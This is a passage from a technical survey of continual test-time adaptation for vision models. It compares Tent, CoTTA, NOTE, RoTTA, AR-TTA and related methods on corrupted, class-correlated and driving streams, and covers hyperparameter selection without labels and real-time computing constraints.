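| Tent, never reset | 61.5% | 56.0% | 70.9% | 50.3% | 32.0% |
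| CoTTA | 61.4% | 56.8% | 70.7% | 46.4% | 33.8% |
| GTTA with style transfer | 66.7% | 61.6% | 74.7% | 60.3% | 44.8% |

Tent does worse than plain re-estimation on all five drives. The episodic version of Tent, which discards its updates after each frame, scores 52.6% on the dynamic drive, the same as re-estimation. The 2.3 points that Tent loses there must therefore come from carrying its updates from frame to frame.

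The running average takes no gradient steps. It moves the stored mean a fraction α of the way towards each new frame's mean, and does the same for the variance:

$$\hat{\mu}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\mu_t$$

Averaging over previous frames suits gradual change because those frames have almost the same weather as the current one, so the average reduces noise without adding much lag. It beats re-estimation on four of the five drives, but not on the highway, where the mix of classes also changes. The best of these statistical methods on the highway, at 37.2%, gives the source statistics 90% of the weight and the current frame 10%.

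GTTA scores highest in the table on every drive, but it trains on labelled source images. On the dynamic drive, training only on source images restyled to look like the test frames gives 59.1%, while self-training without restyling gives 50.3%. Most of GTTA's lead therefore comes from correct labels rather than better use of the unlabelled frames.

Two smaller tests removed the gradual change. When the day-night drive started at sunset, so that the model went straight from noon images to night, the source model scored 43.8%, re-estimation 52.8%, the running average 54.3% and GTTA 59.7%. Marsden and colleagues did not include Tent or CoTTA in that test. On clear images with no shift, re-estimation lowered the score from 78.4% to 76.6%, because a single frame gives only a rough estimate of the right statistics.

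### Does a slow teacher explain CoTTA's result?

On the dynamic drive, CoTTA scores 6.2 points below re-estimation and slightly below the unadapted source model. Marsden and colleagues attribute this to the teacher always lagging behind the current conditions.

The lag is certainly large. A day-night cycle takes 1,200 frames, not much longer than the teacher's usual lag of about 1,000 updates. If the student's weights swung back and forth once per cycle, with one update per frame, the size of the teacher's swing relative to the student's would be

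$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (2\pi \cdot 1000/1200)^2}} \approx 0.19$$

The teacher would therefore settle near an average of day and night.

But lag alone doesn't fully explain the gap. A teacher that stayed at the source weights would score about the same as batch-norm re-estimation, because CoTTA also takes its statistics from the current frame. CoTTA scored 6.2 points less, so its teacher must have moved to weights that are worse than the source weights. Those weights could be suited to earlier weather, or they could result from accumulated errors. On the single day-night cycle, CoTTA was only 0.6 points behind re-estimation. This favours accumulated errors, because the lag is the same on both drives but the dynamic drive is five times as long. However, the dynamic drive also mixes fog and rain with darkness, so length is not the only difference.

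CoTTA's results on the severity ramp also suggest that lag may not be the main cause of its errors on CarlaTTA. The teacher lagged on the ramp too, yet its error on severe ImageNet-C images fell by almost 20 points. Each update on the ramp used 64 different photographs, while each update on CarlaTTA used one frame that closely resembled the previous one. Noisier gradients and repeated mistakes on near-identical frames may have done more harm than the lag. Restoring the source weights after each day-night cycle could separate these causes, because it would remove the accumulated errors but leave the lag within each cycle.

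CoTTA did better on real photographs. In the CoTTA paper, Wang and colleagues adapted a segmentation model trained on clear street scenes to photographs of fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the four conditions ten times. The average mIoU was 56.7% for the source model, 52.0% for batch-norm re-estimation, 52.3% for Tent and 58.6% for CoTTA, a gain of only about two points over the source model. This doesn't contradict the CarlaTTA result, because the conditions here change abruptly and the network was a transformer rather than a ResNet.

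### Objects, paintings and sketches

*Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* used two datasets without artificial corruption. CORe50 contains short videos of 50 household objects, held in the hand and filmed in 11 places with different backgrounds and lighting. DomainNet-126 shows the same 126 classes in real photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. The source models were ResNet-50s, and the effective batch size was 400 in the short runs.

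The researchers tuned Tent's learning rate for each experiment. They used CoTTA's default learning rate but tuned its teacher factor and restoration probability, and switched off its augmentation because it made results worse. Averaging their accuracies over the new domains alone gives this comparison:

| Source data → test data | Source model | Re-estimation | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
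| CORe50, outdoor → indoor | 48.0% | 58.4% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| CORe50, one place → ten others | 38.9% | 57.5% | 62.0% | 61.5% |
| DomainNet, photographs → other styles | 54.9% | 55.1% | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| DomainNet, paintings → other styles | 58.4% | 60.8% | 63.3% | 65.0% |

The researchers conclude that Tent is the better method for short runs. This holds on CORe50, but on DomainNet CoTTA matches or beats Tent on the new domains. Tent leads in the researchers' averages because these also include accuracy on held-out source images before and after adaptation, and CoTTA lost more accuracy on those images. When the models adapted from paintings to the other styles, CoTTA's accuracy on paintings fell from 97.3% to 84.0%, while Tent's fell from 97.4% to 92.0%. The better method therefore depends on whether the original conditions will return.

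The long run repeated the sequence of paintings, clip art and sketches many times. Tent's accuracy soon declined, while CoTTA's kept improving and passed Tent's best. The comparison favours CoTTA, though, because Tent's learning rate was tuned for a single pass and no lower rate was tried. The paper also notes that CoTTA might decline later, and the results over 20 passes in the previous section suggest this is a real possibility.

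CORe50's images come from video, but this experiment did not keep the frames in order. One test batch that the researchers show contains at least ten different objects, whereas 400 consecutive frames would show only two or three. The results therefore cover natural changes in background and lighting, but not the clustering of classes that a live camera would add.

### A batch with only one class

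Batch-norm re-estimation relies on normalization with batch statistics to remove irrelevant differences, such as the effect of fog, and keep those that identify the class. When a batch contains only one class, the batch average also includes features of that class, so normalization can remove them too.

For example, a network might classify images by one activation, which after normalisation should be above zero for lorries and below zero for ships. In fog, the activations before normalisation are 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.3 for four lorries, and −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for four ships. The mean and standard deviation stored from clear weather are 1.5 and 1.02.

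| Statistics used | Lorries after normalisation | Lorries classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| From all eight images (mean 1.0) | 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 4 of 4 |
| From the four lorries alone (mean 2.0) | −1.3, −0.4, 0.4, 1.3 | 2 of 4 |
| Stored from clear weather (mean 1.5) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4 of 4 |

When the batch contains only lorries, re-estimation subtracts the feature that identifies them as lorries. It also divides by their small standard deviation of 0.22, which magnifies minor differences between them. The model now gives one lorry a 79% probability of being a ship, although the source model would have classified all four correctly.

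Entropy minimisation makes this worse. Two lorries lie on each side of the boundary at equal distances, so Tent's gradient is zero for the shift β but not for the scale γ. Updating γ makes the model more confident in all four predictions, including the two wrong ones.

Better statistics would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the mixed batch, so that Tent classifies all four lorries correctly. Every prediction still pushes β in the same direction. With a learning rate of 1, as in the earlier toy example, five updates on these lorries move the boundary from 0 to about −0.5. Tent would then classify a ship with a normalised activation of −0.3 as a lorry, because it has adapted to how often lorries appeared in the last few seconds, which is unrelated to what a ship looks like.

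### What happens on correlated streams

Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured this effect by reordering the corruption datasets. For the two CIFAR datasets, they drew the class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter sets how strongly the classes cluster in time. For ImageNet-C, they sorted the images by class. The source model was a ResNet-18 and batches had 64 images. Each cell gives the error rate on a shuffled stream, then on a correlated one:

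| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 42.3% | 66.6% | 86.1% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 21.6% → 73.4% | 46.6% → 65.0% | 76.0% → 96.9% |
| Tent | 18.8% → 76.4% | 40.3% → 66.9% | 76.0% → 96.9% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% → 75.5% | 44.3% → 64.2% | 71.5% → 97.0% |
| LAME | 44.1% → 36.2% | 68.8% → 63.3% | 86.3% → 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% → 21.1% | 46.4% → 47.0% | 70.3% → 80.6% |

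Both streams contain the same images, so the order alone raises CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C from 17.8% to 75.5%. Most of the increase comes from the batch statistics. Re-estimating them without any learning already gives an error of 73.4%, and Tent and CoTTA are only two or three points higher. CoTTA's averaged teacher and random restoration do not prevent this because they control the weights, not the statistics.

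Larger batches help most of these methods because they are more likely to include several classes. But they take longer to collect, and if the scene changes slowly, a batch might have to cover several minutes.

Gong and colleagues also ran the methods on three naturally ordered streams. One was the KITTI driving dataset with artificial rain, and the other two, HARTH and ExtraSensory, contain body-sensor and smartphone readings from people going about their day. These are error rates:

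| Method | KITTI | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 12.3% | 62.6% | 50.2% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 35.4% | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| Tent | 39.6% | 64.1% | 56.0% |
| CoTTA | 35.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |
| LAME | 11.3% | 61.0% | 50.7% |
| NOTE | 10.9% | 51.0% | 45.4% |

Tent and CoTTA are worse than no adaptation on KITTI and both sensor datasets, so their failure is not an artefact of sorting images. On KITTI, the standard deviations over three runs are between two and four points, so the differences between the source model, LAME and NOTE could be due to chance. NOTE's gains on the two sensor datasets are larger.

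### LAME and NOTE

LAME leaves the model's weights and statistics unchanged. It adjusts the output probabilities for a batch by letting similar images influence one another's labels, while discouraging large departures from the source model's predictions. If five neighbouring frames show the same lorry and the source model classifies four correctly, LAME can correct the fifth. This works when neighbours usually share a class. In a shuffled stream they usually don't, and LAME does slightly worse than the source model.

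NOTE changes both the statistics and the data used for training. Its normalisation layer starts from the stored mean μ̄ and corrects it for each image separately, but only if the image's own mean μ̃ is further away than chance would explain:

$$\mu = \bar{\mu} + \psi(\tilde{\mu} - \bar{\mu};\, \lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{4\,\bar{\sigma}}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Here σ̄ is the stored standard deviation, and *L* is the number of positions in the feature map, over which the layer averages to get μ̃. The function ψ gives zero for any difference smaller than λ and shrinks larger differences towards zero by λ. If μ̄ is 2, σ̄ is 1 and *L* is 64, then λ is 0.5. The layer then uses the stored mean of 2 for an image whose own mean is 2.3, and uses 2.7 for an image whose own mean is 3.2. It treats the variance in the same way. The layer never averages over a batch, so a run of lorry images can't make it remove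 the features that lorries share, and the model can predict on one image at a time.

For training, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 test images, balanced by predicted class. If the memory is full of lorries and the model labels a new image as a ship, the ship replaces a random lorry. A new lorry enters only with a probability equal to the number of lorries in memory divided by the number seen so far. If the memory holds 16 lorries and 160 have appeared, the chance is 10%. NOTE takes one entropy-minimising step on this memory for every 64 test images.

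On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream, the error was 21.1% with both parts, compared with 24.6% with the new normalisation alone and 27.5% with the memory alone. The main practical drawback is that Gong and colleagues put the new layers into the network before training it on the source data. Someone who receives a trained model with ordinary batch normalisation could not do this.

### Driving datasets and the cost of batch statistics

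Sójka, Cygert and colleagues, in *AR-TTA*, tested several methods on two driving streams. (Sójka also led the later study of fixed teachers described in the previous section.) CLAD-C comes from real recordings by day and night. SHIFT-C is simulated, and its source model learned only from clear daytime scenes before meeting 14 other combinations of weather and light. The task was to classify objects, with a ResNet-50. These are average accuracies:

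| Method | CLAD-C by day | CLAD-C by night | CLAD-C overall | SHIFT-C overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 86.2% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 71.1% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| Tent | 71.4% | 70.3% | 71.1% | 82.7% |
| CoTTA | 71.1% | 73.2% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| EATA | 71.2% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 86.1% |
| SAR | 71.2% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 86.0% |
| AR-TTA | 86.4% | 75.3% | 82.6% | 93.7% |

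On CLAD-C, every method that takes its statistics from the current batch is about 10 points less accurate than the frozen source model. The drop is largest in daytime, when the source model is already most accurate, and it affects rare classes most. When accuracy is averaged over classes instead of images, the source model scores 54.1%, Tent 40.1% and CoTTA 38.6%.

The order of conditions in SHIFT-C helps to distinguish the damage caused by re-estimating the statistics from the damage caused by updating the model. In the first condition, a cloudy day, the source model's accuracy is 97.6%, while re-estimation, Tent and CoTTA all drop immediately to about 90% because of the re-estimated statistics. By the last condition, a foggy night, Tent (77.6%) and CoTTA (64.9%) have fallen behind re-estimation (84.0%) because of their updates.

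SAR avoids this second kind of damage. But its accuracy is identical to re-estimation's in every SHIFT-C condition, so its updates evidently changed almost nothing and did not recover the accuracy lost to the batch statistics.

The AR-TTA paper does not give the batch size, which matters a great deal here. The batches were probably very small, because re-estimation reached 75.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, whereas Marsden and colleagues measured 76.8% with the same network and a buffer of only 16 images. Larger batches might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

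AR-TTA keeps CoTTA's averaged teacher and adds a small memory of labelled source images, which it blends with the test images during training. It also mixes the stored statistics φ<sub>S</sub> with those of the current batch φ<sub>T</sub>:

$$\phi = (1-\beta)\,\phi_S + \beta\,\phi_T$$

AR-TTA raises the weight β as the distance grows between the current batch's statistics and those used for the previous batch, and it smooths β over time. Without a shift, the model therefore stays close to its stored statistics. A batch full of lorries can raise β just as fog does, since both move the statistics, but smoothing limits the effect of any one batch.

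In an ablation on CLAD-C, a plain averaged teacher scored 70.6%. Mixing the statistics raised this to 82.2%, adding the source images made no difference, and blending them with test images raised it to 82.6%. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing the statistics added only 0.4 points, while adding the source images and blending them with test images together added 3.1. Developing the method on corruptions alone would therefore have given little reason to keep the mixed statistics, which matter most for driving.

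Sójka and colleagues conclude in the AR-TTA paper that corruption benchmarks are a poor guide to performance in practice. Their results support this for streams like CLAD-C. But the source model was already good at these tasks, which left little room for improvement. AR-TTA beats it by only 0.9 points on CLAD-C and 0.3 on SHIFT-C, so a frozen model would have been nearly as good and much simpler.

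### When the classes cluster and the conditions change

A real drive combines clustered classes with changing weather. Yuan, Xie and Li, in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, tested this combination and proposed a method for it, RoTTA. They applied 15 corruptions in turn at severity 5, with correlated classes and batches of 64. The source models were the usual WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10-C and ResNeXt-29 for CIFAR-100-C. For DomainNet, they trained a ResNet-101 on each of six styles and adapted it to the other five in turn. These are average error rates:

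| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% | 72.7% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 75.2% | 52.9% | 77.3% |
| Tent | 86.0% | 92.8% | 85.8% |
| CoTTA | 83.2% | 52.2% | 81.9% |
| LAME | 39.5% | 40.5% | 71.4% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% | 88.0% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% | 69.2% |

Tent and CoTTA do worse than the source model on all three datasets, although CoTTA is only modestly worse on CIFAR-100-C, where its error is slightly below that of re-estimation. NOTE does well on CIFAR-10-C but collapses on the other two. On CIFAR-100-C its error rises from 45.7% on the first corruption to 98.2% on the last, so its balanced memory did not stop errors from accumulating as the corruptions changed. NOTE may have been at a disadvantage because Yuan's group used publicly available source models, whereas Gong's group trained its models with NOTE's own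 layers.

LAME beats the source model on all three datasets, and it can't accumulate errors because it never changes the weights. But it relies on the source model's predictions. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, LAME's error is 73.2%, slightly worse than the source model's 72.3%, because LAME can't use neighbouring images to correct a prediction if the source model gets most of them wrong.

RoTTA has three main parts. It normalises with a running average of statistics, which moves 5% of the way towards those of a 64-image memory at each update. The memory is balanced by predicted class, like NOTE's, but it also favours recent and confident images. Finally, a student learns from an averaged teacher, with the loss for each stored image weighted by

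$$E(A) = \frac{e^{-A/64}}{1 + e^{-A/64}}$$

where *A* is the number of test images that have arrived since that one. A new image has a weight of 0.5, one from 64 images ago 0.27, and one from 192 images ago 0.05. The memory can therefore keep an old ship for the sake of balance without letting its outdated weather influence the model much.

Yuan and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
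|---|---|---|
| Full RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| Statistics from the current batch | 75.4% | 51.3% |
| No memory | 47.1% | 46.3% |
| Entropy minimisation instead of the teacher and weighting | 78.2% | 95.0% |

In the last row, entropy minimisation, which Tent uses, collapsed even with stable statistics and a balanced memory. Correcting for the clustered classes is therefore necessary on such streams but not sufficient. The averaged teacher, which failed to protect CoTTA, is useful once the statistics are stable and the memory is balanced. These results cover only 15 corruptions, and RoTTA can also collapse on longer streams. It was one of the methods in which the later fixed-teacher study replaced the averaged teacher to prevent this.

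### Using the similarity of video frames

NOTE and RoTTA are designed to make a correlated stream look like a shuffled one. Another approach uses the correlation, since the last few frames are the best available guide to the next.

*Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (2023) applies this idea to segmentation. The network also has a self-supervised task, whose target comes from the image itself. For each new frame, the model trains on this task using a sliding window of the current and previous frames, then segments the new frame. In later work of this kind, the self-supervised task is to reconstruct hidden patches of the image. A run of lorries is less likely to harm the model than under Tent, because the reconstruction task does not directly reward predicting "lorry" every time.

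The online version outperformed an offline version that trained on every frame of the video before predicting. The offline version had strictly more data, so the online version's advantage must come from concentrating on recent frames, which the paper calls locality. The paper's theory describes a trade-off between bias and variance, in which a longer window reduces noise but includes frames that are less like the current one. Similarly, a lower learning rate in the tracking model described earlier reduces noise but increases lag.

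The experiments treat each video independently, so they don't show how the model would perform after weeks of continuous updates. The approach also needs a network trained with the second task from the start, so it doesn't fit the strict setting of Tent and CoTTA, which allows any trained classifier.

Swinnen and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Remembering by Reconstructing*, adapt far fewer numbers. Before deployment, they train a small set of extra weights Δ<sub>*k*</sub> for each known environment, using labelled data. During the stream, the model uses a weighted mixture,

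$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_k c_k\,\Delta_k,$$

and test-time training changes only the coefficients *c<sub>k</sub>*. Every 16 frames, one gradient step makes the mixture better at reconstructing hidden patches of recent frames. On entering a garage, the coefficient for the garage rises because those weights reconstruct garages best. The weights for other environments stay intact, so the model can forget them temporarily and recover them later.

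They used camera glasses to record a continuous walk through five environments, and measured segmentation with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the predicted and true regions. The base model scored 0.302, an equal mixture of all the extra weights 0.410, and the adaptive mixture 0.458. A model given the identity of the environment scored 0.475. Picking one set of weights by comparing each frame with stored examples of the environments scored 0.448, so test-time training improved only slightly on this simpler method.

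The same method also worked on an action-recognition stream assembled from short clips, with abrupt switches between rooms and camera positions. Accuracy was 64.5% for the base model, 67.8% for selection by comparison and 69.9% for the adaptive mixture.

The walk is one of the few tests with real, gradual transitions between places, but its main scores exclude stretches through environments absent from the training data. The scores therefore measure how well the model recognises familiar places more than how well it performs between them. Another module, rather than a human annotator, generated the "true" regions, so a high score means agreement with that module's output. Swinnen and Tuytelaars compare their method with continual-learning methods but not with Tent or CoTTA, which use no labelled data from new environments.

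## How tuning, computing time and architecture change the ranking

The ranking of methods can also change on the same test images, depending on how the settings were chosen, whether the stream pauses until each update finishes, and which source model is used.

### Choosing settings without labels

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces TTAB, a benchmark that compares eleven methods, including Tent and CoTTA, under common conditions. It covers corruptions, changes in style and in the mix of classes, and misleading correlations, such as a link between a bird's species and its background. The paper describes three pitfalls: good settings are very hard to choose, results vary with the source model, and no method handles every kind of shift.

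The learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch affect more methods than any other settings, since nearly every method that trains weights has both. On CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, a bad combination of the two lowered Tent's accuracy by up to 59.2%.

Developers normally try several hyperparameter values on labelled validation data, but test-time adaptation has no such data. Choosing the setting with the lowest entropy requires no labels, but it could select the worst setting, because a higher learning rate often lowers entropy and a collapsed model can have an entropy of zero.

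Other label-free scores have a mixed record. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) tested several with the model reset after every batch and found that they worked for Tent on CIFAR-10-C. On Office-Home, which contains photographs, product images, clip art and artwork, even the best possible settings gained only 2 to 3% over the unadapted model, and selecting by these scores failed to pick the unadapted model when adaptation made results worse. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports a similar problem with medical scans, where entropy and consistency fluctuate so much that performance is unstable across medical centres.

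A better score may not exist. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, point out that two deployments can look the same in the available evidence and still have different best methods, so no rule based on that evidence can choose correctly in both. They analyse a Gaussian model with two options, doing nothing or recentring the data on the mean of a batch of *n* samples. Recentring is better only when the shift exceeds a critical size, which is proportional to 1/√*n*.

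A simplified calculation shows where this rate comes from. Suppose the true mean has moved by δ and single samples have standard deviation σ. The old mean then has a squared error of δ², while the batch mean has an average squared error of σ²/*n*. Recentring wins when

$$\delta > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With σ = 1, the critical shift is 0.25 for batches of 16 and 0.125 for batches of 64. If the mean of a batch of 16 differs from the stored mean by 0.2, the user can't tell whether the distribution has shifted or the batch was unusual.

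More data would settle that case but not every case. When Jhawar and Wang changed only the structure of the deployment on CIFAR-100-C and DomainNet-126, the best choice reversed, although evidence that ignored the order of the images stayed the same. For example, the source model has the same average confidence on a shuffled stream as on the same images sorted by class, but batch-norm re-estimation usually helps on the shuffled stream and does harm on the sorted one.

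### Tuning with labels

Zhao and colleagues also used true labels, which real users don't have, to choose the best number of gradient steps for each batch. They took up to 50 steps and passed the version of the model with the best predictions on to the next batch. Accuracy improved on the first few batches and then dropped quickly, evidently because the best weights for one batch were a poor starting point for later ones.

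They then compared episodic and online versions of the methods. In the episodic versions, labels determine how many steps to take on each batch. In the online versions, labels also guide a search for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps. These are error rates:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10.1 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 44.3% | 82.4% | 12.8% | 39.5% |
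| Batch-norm re-estimation | 27.5% | 72.3% | 19.0% | 27.6% |
| Tent, episodic | 26.9% | 70.3% | 18.6% | 26.1% |
| Tent, online | 21.7% | 61.9% | 17.9% | 22.7% |
| CoTTA, episodic | 25.3% | 94.0% | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| CoTTA, online | 42.5% | 94.4% | 39.4% | 31.7% |

CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of ordinary photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. On CIFAR-10.1, where the source model already does well, every adapted version in the table does worse than the unadapted model, even when labels guide the tuning.

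CoTTA's online error of 42.5% on CIFAR-10-C is far above the 16.2% in the original paper. The source models' errors are almost the same (44.3% and 43.5%), so a harder test doesn't explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that the hyperparameter search covered only the learning rate and the number of steps, with CoTTA's other settings taken from earlier work. Those settings include the teacher factor, restoration probability and confidence threshold, which are all known to affect CoTTA's performance. A search that is thorough for Tent can therefore leave CoTTA badly tuned.

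Tuning with labels can also make a method look too good. MEMO minimises the entropy of its average prediction over altered copies of an image. On uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images with strongly clustered classes, episodic MEMO had an error of 0.1%, compared with 7.8% for the source model. Many batches in such a stream contain almost only one class, so a model that gives every image the same answer can be right. Someone using labels to select a version of the model would keep that one whenever its answer was correct, which may explain much of MEMO's low error.

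### Learning rates for short and long streams

A setting that works well on the test used to choose it can be a poor choice for a longer stream. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024) tried four learning rates for Tent on four ImageNet-C corruptions. They used a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 and reset the model before each corruption. Average error fell steadily from 56.4% at a rate of 0.0001 to 52.2% at 0.0004, the highest rate they tried.

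Someone tuning Tent on this test would choose a learning rate of at least 0.0004, above its usual 0.00025. But Tent collapses even at its usual settings on the 750,000-image stream described earlier. That collapse doesn't appear in the short test because each run ends after about 780 updates.

Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, measured the effect of length directly. They adapted to the 15 corruptions for either one round or 50 rounds, without resets. Each cell gives the error rate after one round, then after 50:

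| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.3% | 46.8% | 76.7% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 14.5% | 39.3% | 61.9% |
| Tent | 12.6% → 45.8% | 36.0% → 42.3% | 68.5% → 98.1% |
| EATA | 12.4% → 29.8% | 36.4% → 49.3% | 59.0% → 59.8% |

After one round on CIFAR-10-C, Tent and EATA look equally good and both beat re-estimation, but after 50 rounds they differ by 16 points and both are worse than the source model. On CIFAR-100-C, EATA is slightly behind Tent after one round and clearly behind after 50, so its weight penalty does not guarantee stability.

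A small harmful trend is easy to miss in a short test. If useful adaptation adds two points once and bad updates subtract half a point every round, the first round still shows a gain of 1.5 points. After 50 rounds at the same rate, the bad updates would have subtracted 25 points.

The best learning rate seems to depend more on the length of the stream than on the speed of change. In the tracking model from the theory section, the best step size was 0.095 for repeated jumps and 0.072 for drift over the same distance. Using the jump setting during drift raises the mean squared error only from 0.057 to 0.061. But gradual benchmarks such as the severity ramp tend to be longer, so the model has far more time to degrade under a learning rate tuned on the abrupt sequence.

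Lee, Das and colleagues propose a filter that avoids a fixed confidence threshold. It trains on an image only if

$$p_{\text{adapted}}(c) \ge p_{\text{source}}(c),$$

where *c* is the class that the source model predicts. The idea is that correct predictions tend to support one another during training, so their confidence rises, while wrong predictions often lose confidence. With this filter and a term that rewards variety among the predicted classes, Tent's error after 50 rounds was 14.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 38.6% on CIFAR-100-C and 60.9% on TinyImageNet-C. That prevents collapse, but it is at most one point better than re-estimation, which has no learning rate to tune.

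When nobody can check the settings after deployment, it is worth giving up some peak accuracy for a method that tolerates bad settings. RDumb tolerates bad reset intervals, at least on the stream used to choose the interval.

### When the stream does not wait

Most experiments hold back the next batch until the method has finished with the current one. Alfarra and colleagues replaced this with a constant-speed stream. In their main tests, batches arrive exactly as fast as the unadapted network can process them. If the stream delivers *r* batches per unit of time and a method can handle *R*, the method adapts on one batch in every

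$$k = \left\lceil \frac{r}{R} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The most recently adapted version of the model predicts on the batches in between, without learning from them.

Tent takes about three times as long as the stream allows, so *k* is 3. For a corruption with 50,000 images, split into 782 batches of 64, Tent makes only 261 updates. In a domain of 5,000 images, it makes 26 instead of 78. DDA, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each input, has a *k* of 810 and adapts on only one batch per corruption.

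The next table gives average error rates on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The source model is a ResNet-50, the batch size is 64, and the model resets before each corruption:

| Method | Stream waits | Constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Re-estimation blended with source statistics | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tent | 57.3% | 61.6% |
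| CoTTA | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| SAR | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| SHOT | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| EATA | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| DDA | 64.4% | 82.0% |

CoTTA's lead over plain re-estimation shrinks from 7 points to half a point, and CoTTA falls behind the blended version. On ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for scene depth, CoTTA's error rises from 66.4% to 75.6%, which is worse than the source model's 73.9%. Tent's error rises only from 64.5% to 66.8%. CoTTA may have to process 32 altered copies of an image, so it probably misses far more batches than Tent.

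SAR beats Tent when each batch arrives only after the method has finished processing the previous one. When batches arrive at a constant speed, SAR is still better at one-eighth of the standard speed or slower, but Tent is better at a quarter of the standard speed or faster. SAR needs gradients to decide which images to reject, whereas EATA uses only the predictions.

Missing batches can sometimes help. Alfarra and colleagues also ran the corruptions in sequence without resets, starting with brightness and ending with clean images. When the stream paused for each update, Tent and SHOT adapted too closely to the early corruptions and then got worse. When the stream ran at constant speed, they missed batches and so made fewer updates, which limited the decline and made them competitive with EATA and SAR. A user with plenty of computing power might get the same protection by deliberately updating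 on only some batches.

### What a delay costs after a jump and during drift

In the tracking model, a method that updates every *k* batches takes *k* times as long to recover from a jump. With a step size of 0.072, the error takes 31 updates to fall below 0.1 after a jump of 1. At *k* = 3 that is 93 batches, which is longer than a 78-batch ImageNet-C domain, so the method would still be recovering from the first jump when the next one came.

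During drift, the target moves *k* times as far between updates, so the lag grows by a factor of *k*. With the same step size and a drift of 0.01 per batch, the lag rises from 0.14 to about 0.42 at *k* = 3. A larger step size partly makes up for this. The best step size at *k* = 3 is about 0.146, twice the best without delays, so a learning rate tuned on a stream that pauses for each update may be too low for one that doesn't. Alfarra and colleagues found weak evidence of this for Tent. The time limit worsened Tent's results by 4.4 points at the lowest learning rate and 3.7 at the highest.

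CoTTA's teacher usually lags by about 1,000 updates. If CoTTA could adapt on only one batch in ten, that lag would become 10,000 batches, or 640,000 images at a batch size of 64. The teacher could then follow only extremely slow drift, whereas batch-norm re-estimation has no such delay.

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, look for a smaller update that works faster. A linear classifier with *C* classes responds to at most *C* independent directions in its input features, and changes in other directions can't affect its predictions. Their method, GOLD, therefore freezes the feature extractor and adjusts the features *f* along a few directions:

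$$f' = f + V\left(S \odot V^{\top} f\right)$$

The columns of *V* are 64 directions that matter to the classifier, and *S* contains 64 learned scaling factors. If *S* is zero, the features do not change. GOLD updates the directions using gradients from confident test predictions. The GOLD paper reports better accuracy with less computation than earlier continual methods, though GOLD still runs an averaged teacher model, processes an altered copy of each image, and needs class averages from the source data.

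### Missed deadlines and late answers

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, object that the constant-speed protocol assumes a free second copy of the model to cover missed batches. A small device may not have the memory or processing power for one. They also object that the protocol rounds processing time up to a whole number of batch intervals. If a batch arrives every 100 milliseconds, a method that needs 101 milliseconds per batch misses half the batches, the same as one that needs 200.

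Tempora measures time in milliseconds and scores three situations. With hard deadlines, a missed batch earns nothing, so the score is the share of batches answered times the accuracy on them. With a waiting user, every batch gets an answer, but a late answer is worth less. Its value falls by the factor

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1 + d/(T-\lambda)},$$

where *d* is the extra delay, λ the normal response time and *T* the response time at which an answer loses half its value. The third score sets a limit on the total extra computing time and freezes the model once the method has used it up.

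These figures come from ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 and batches of 64 on one graphics card. The model resets before each corruption, and higher scores are better:

| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy, no time limit | Score with a batch every 39.9 ms | Score with *T* = 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% |
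| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% |

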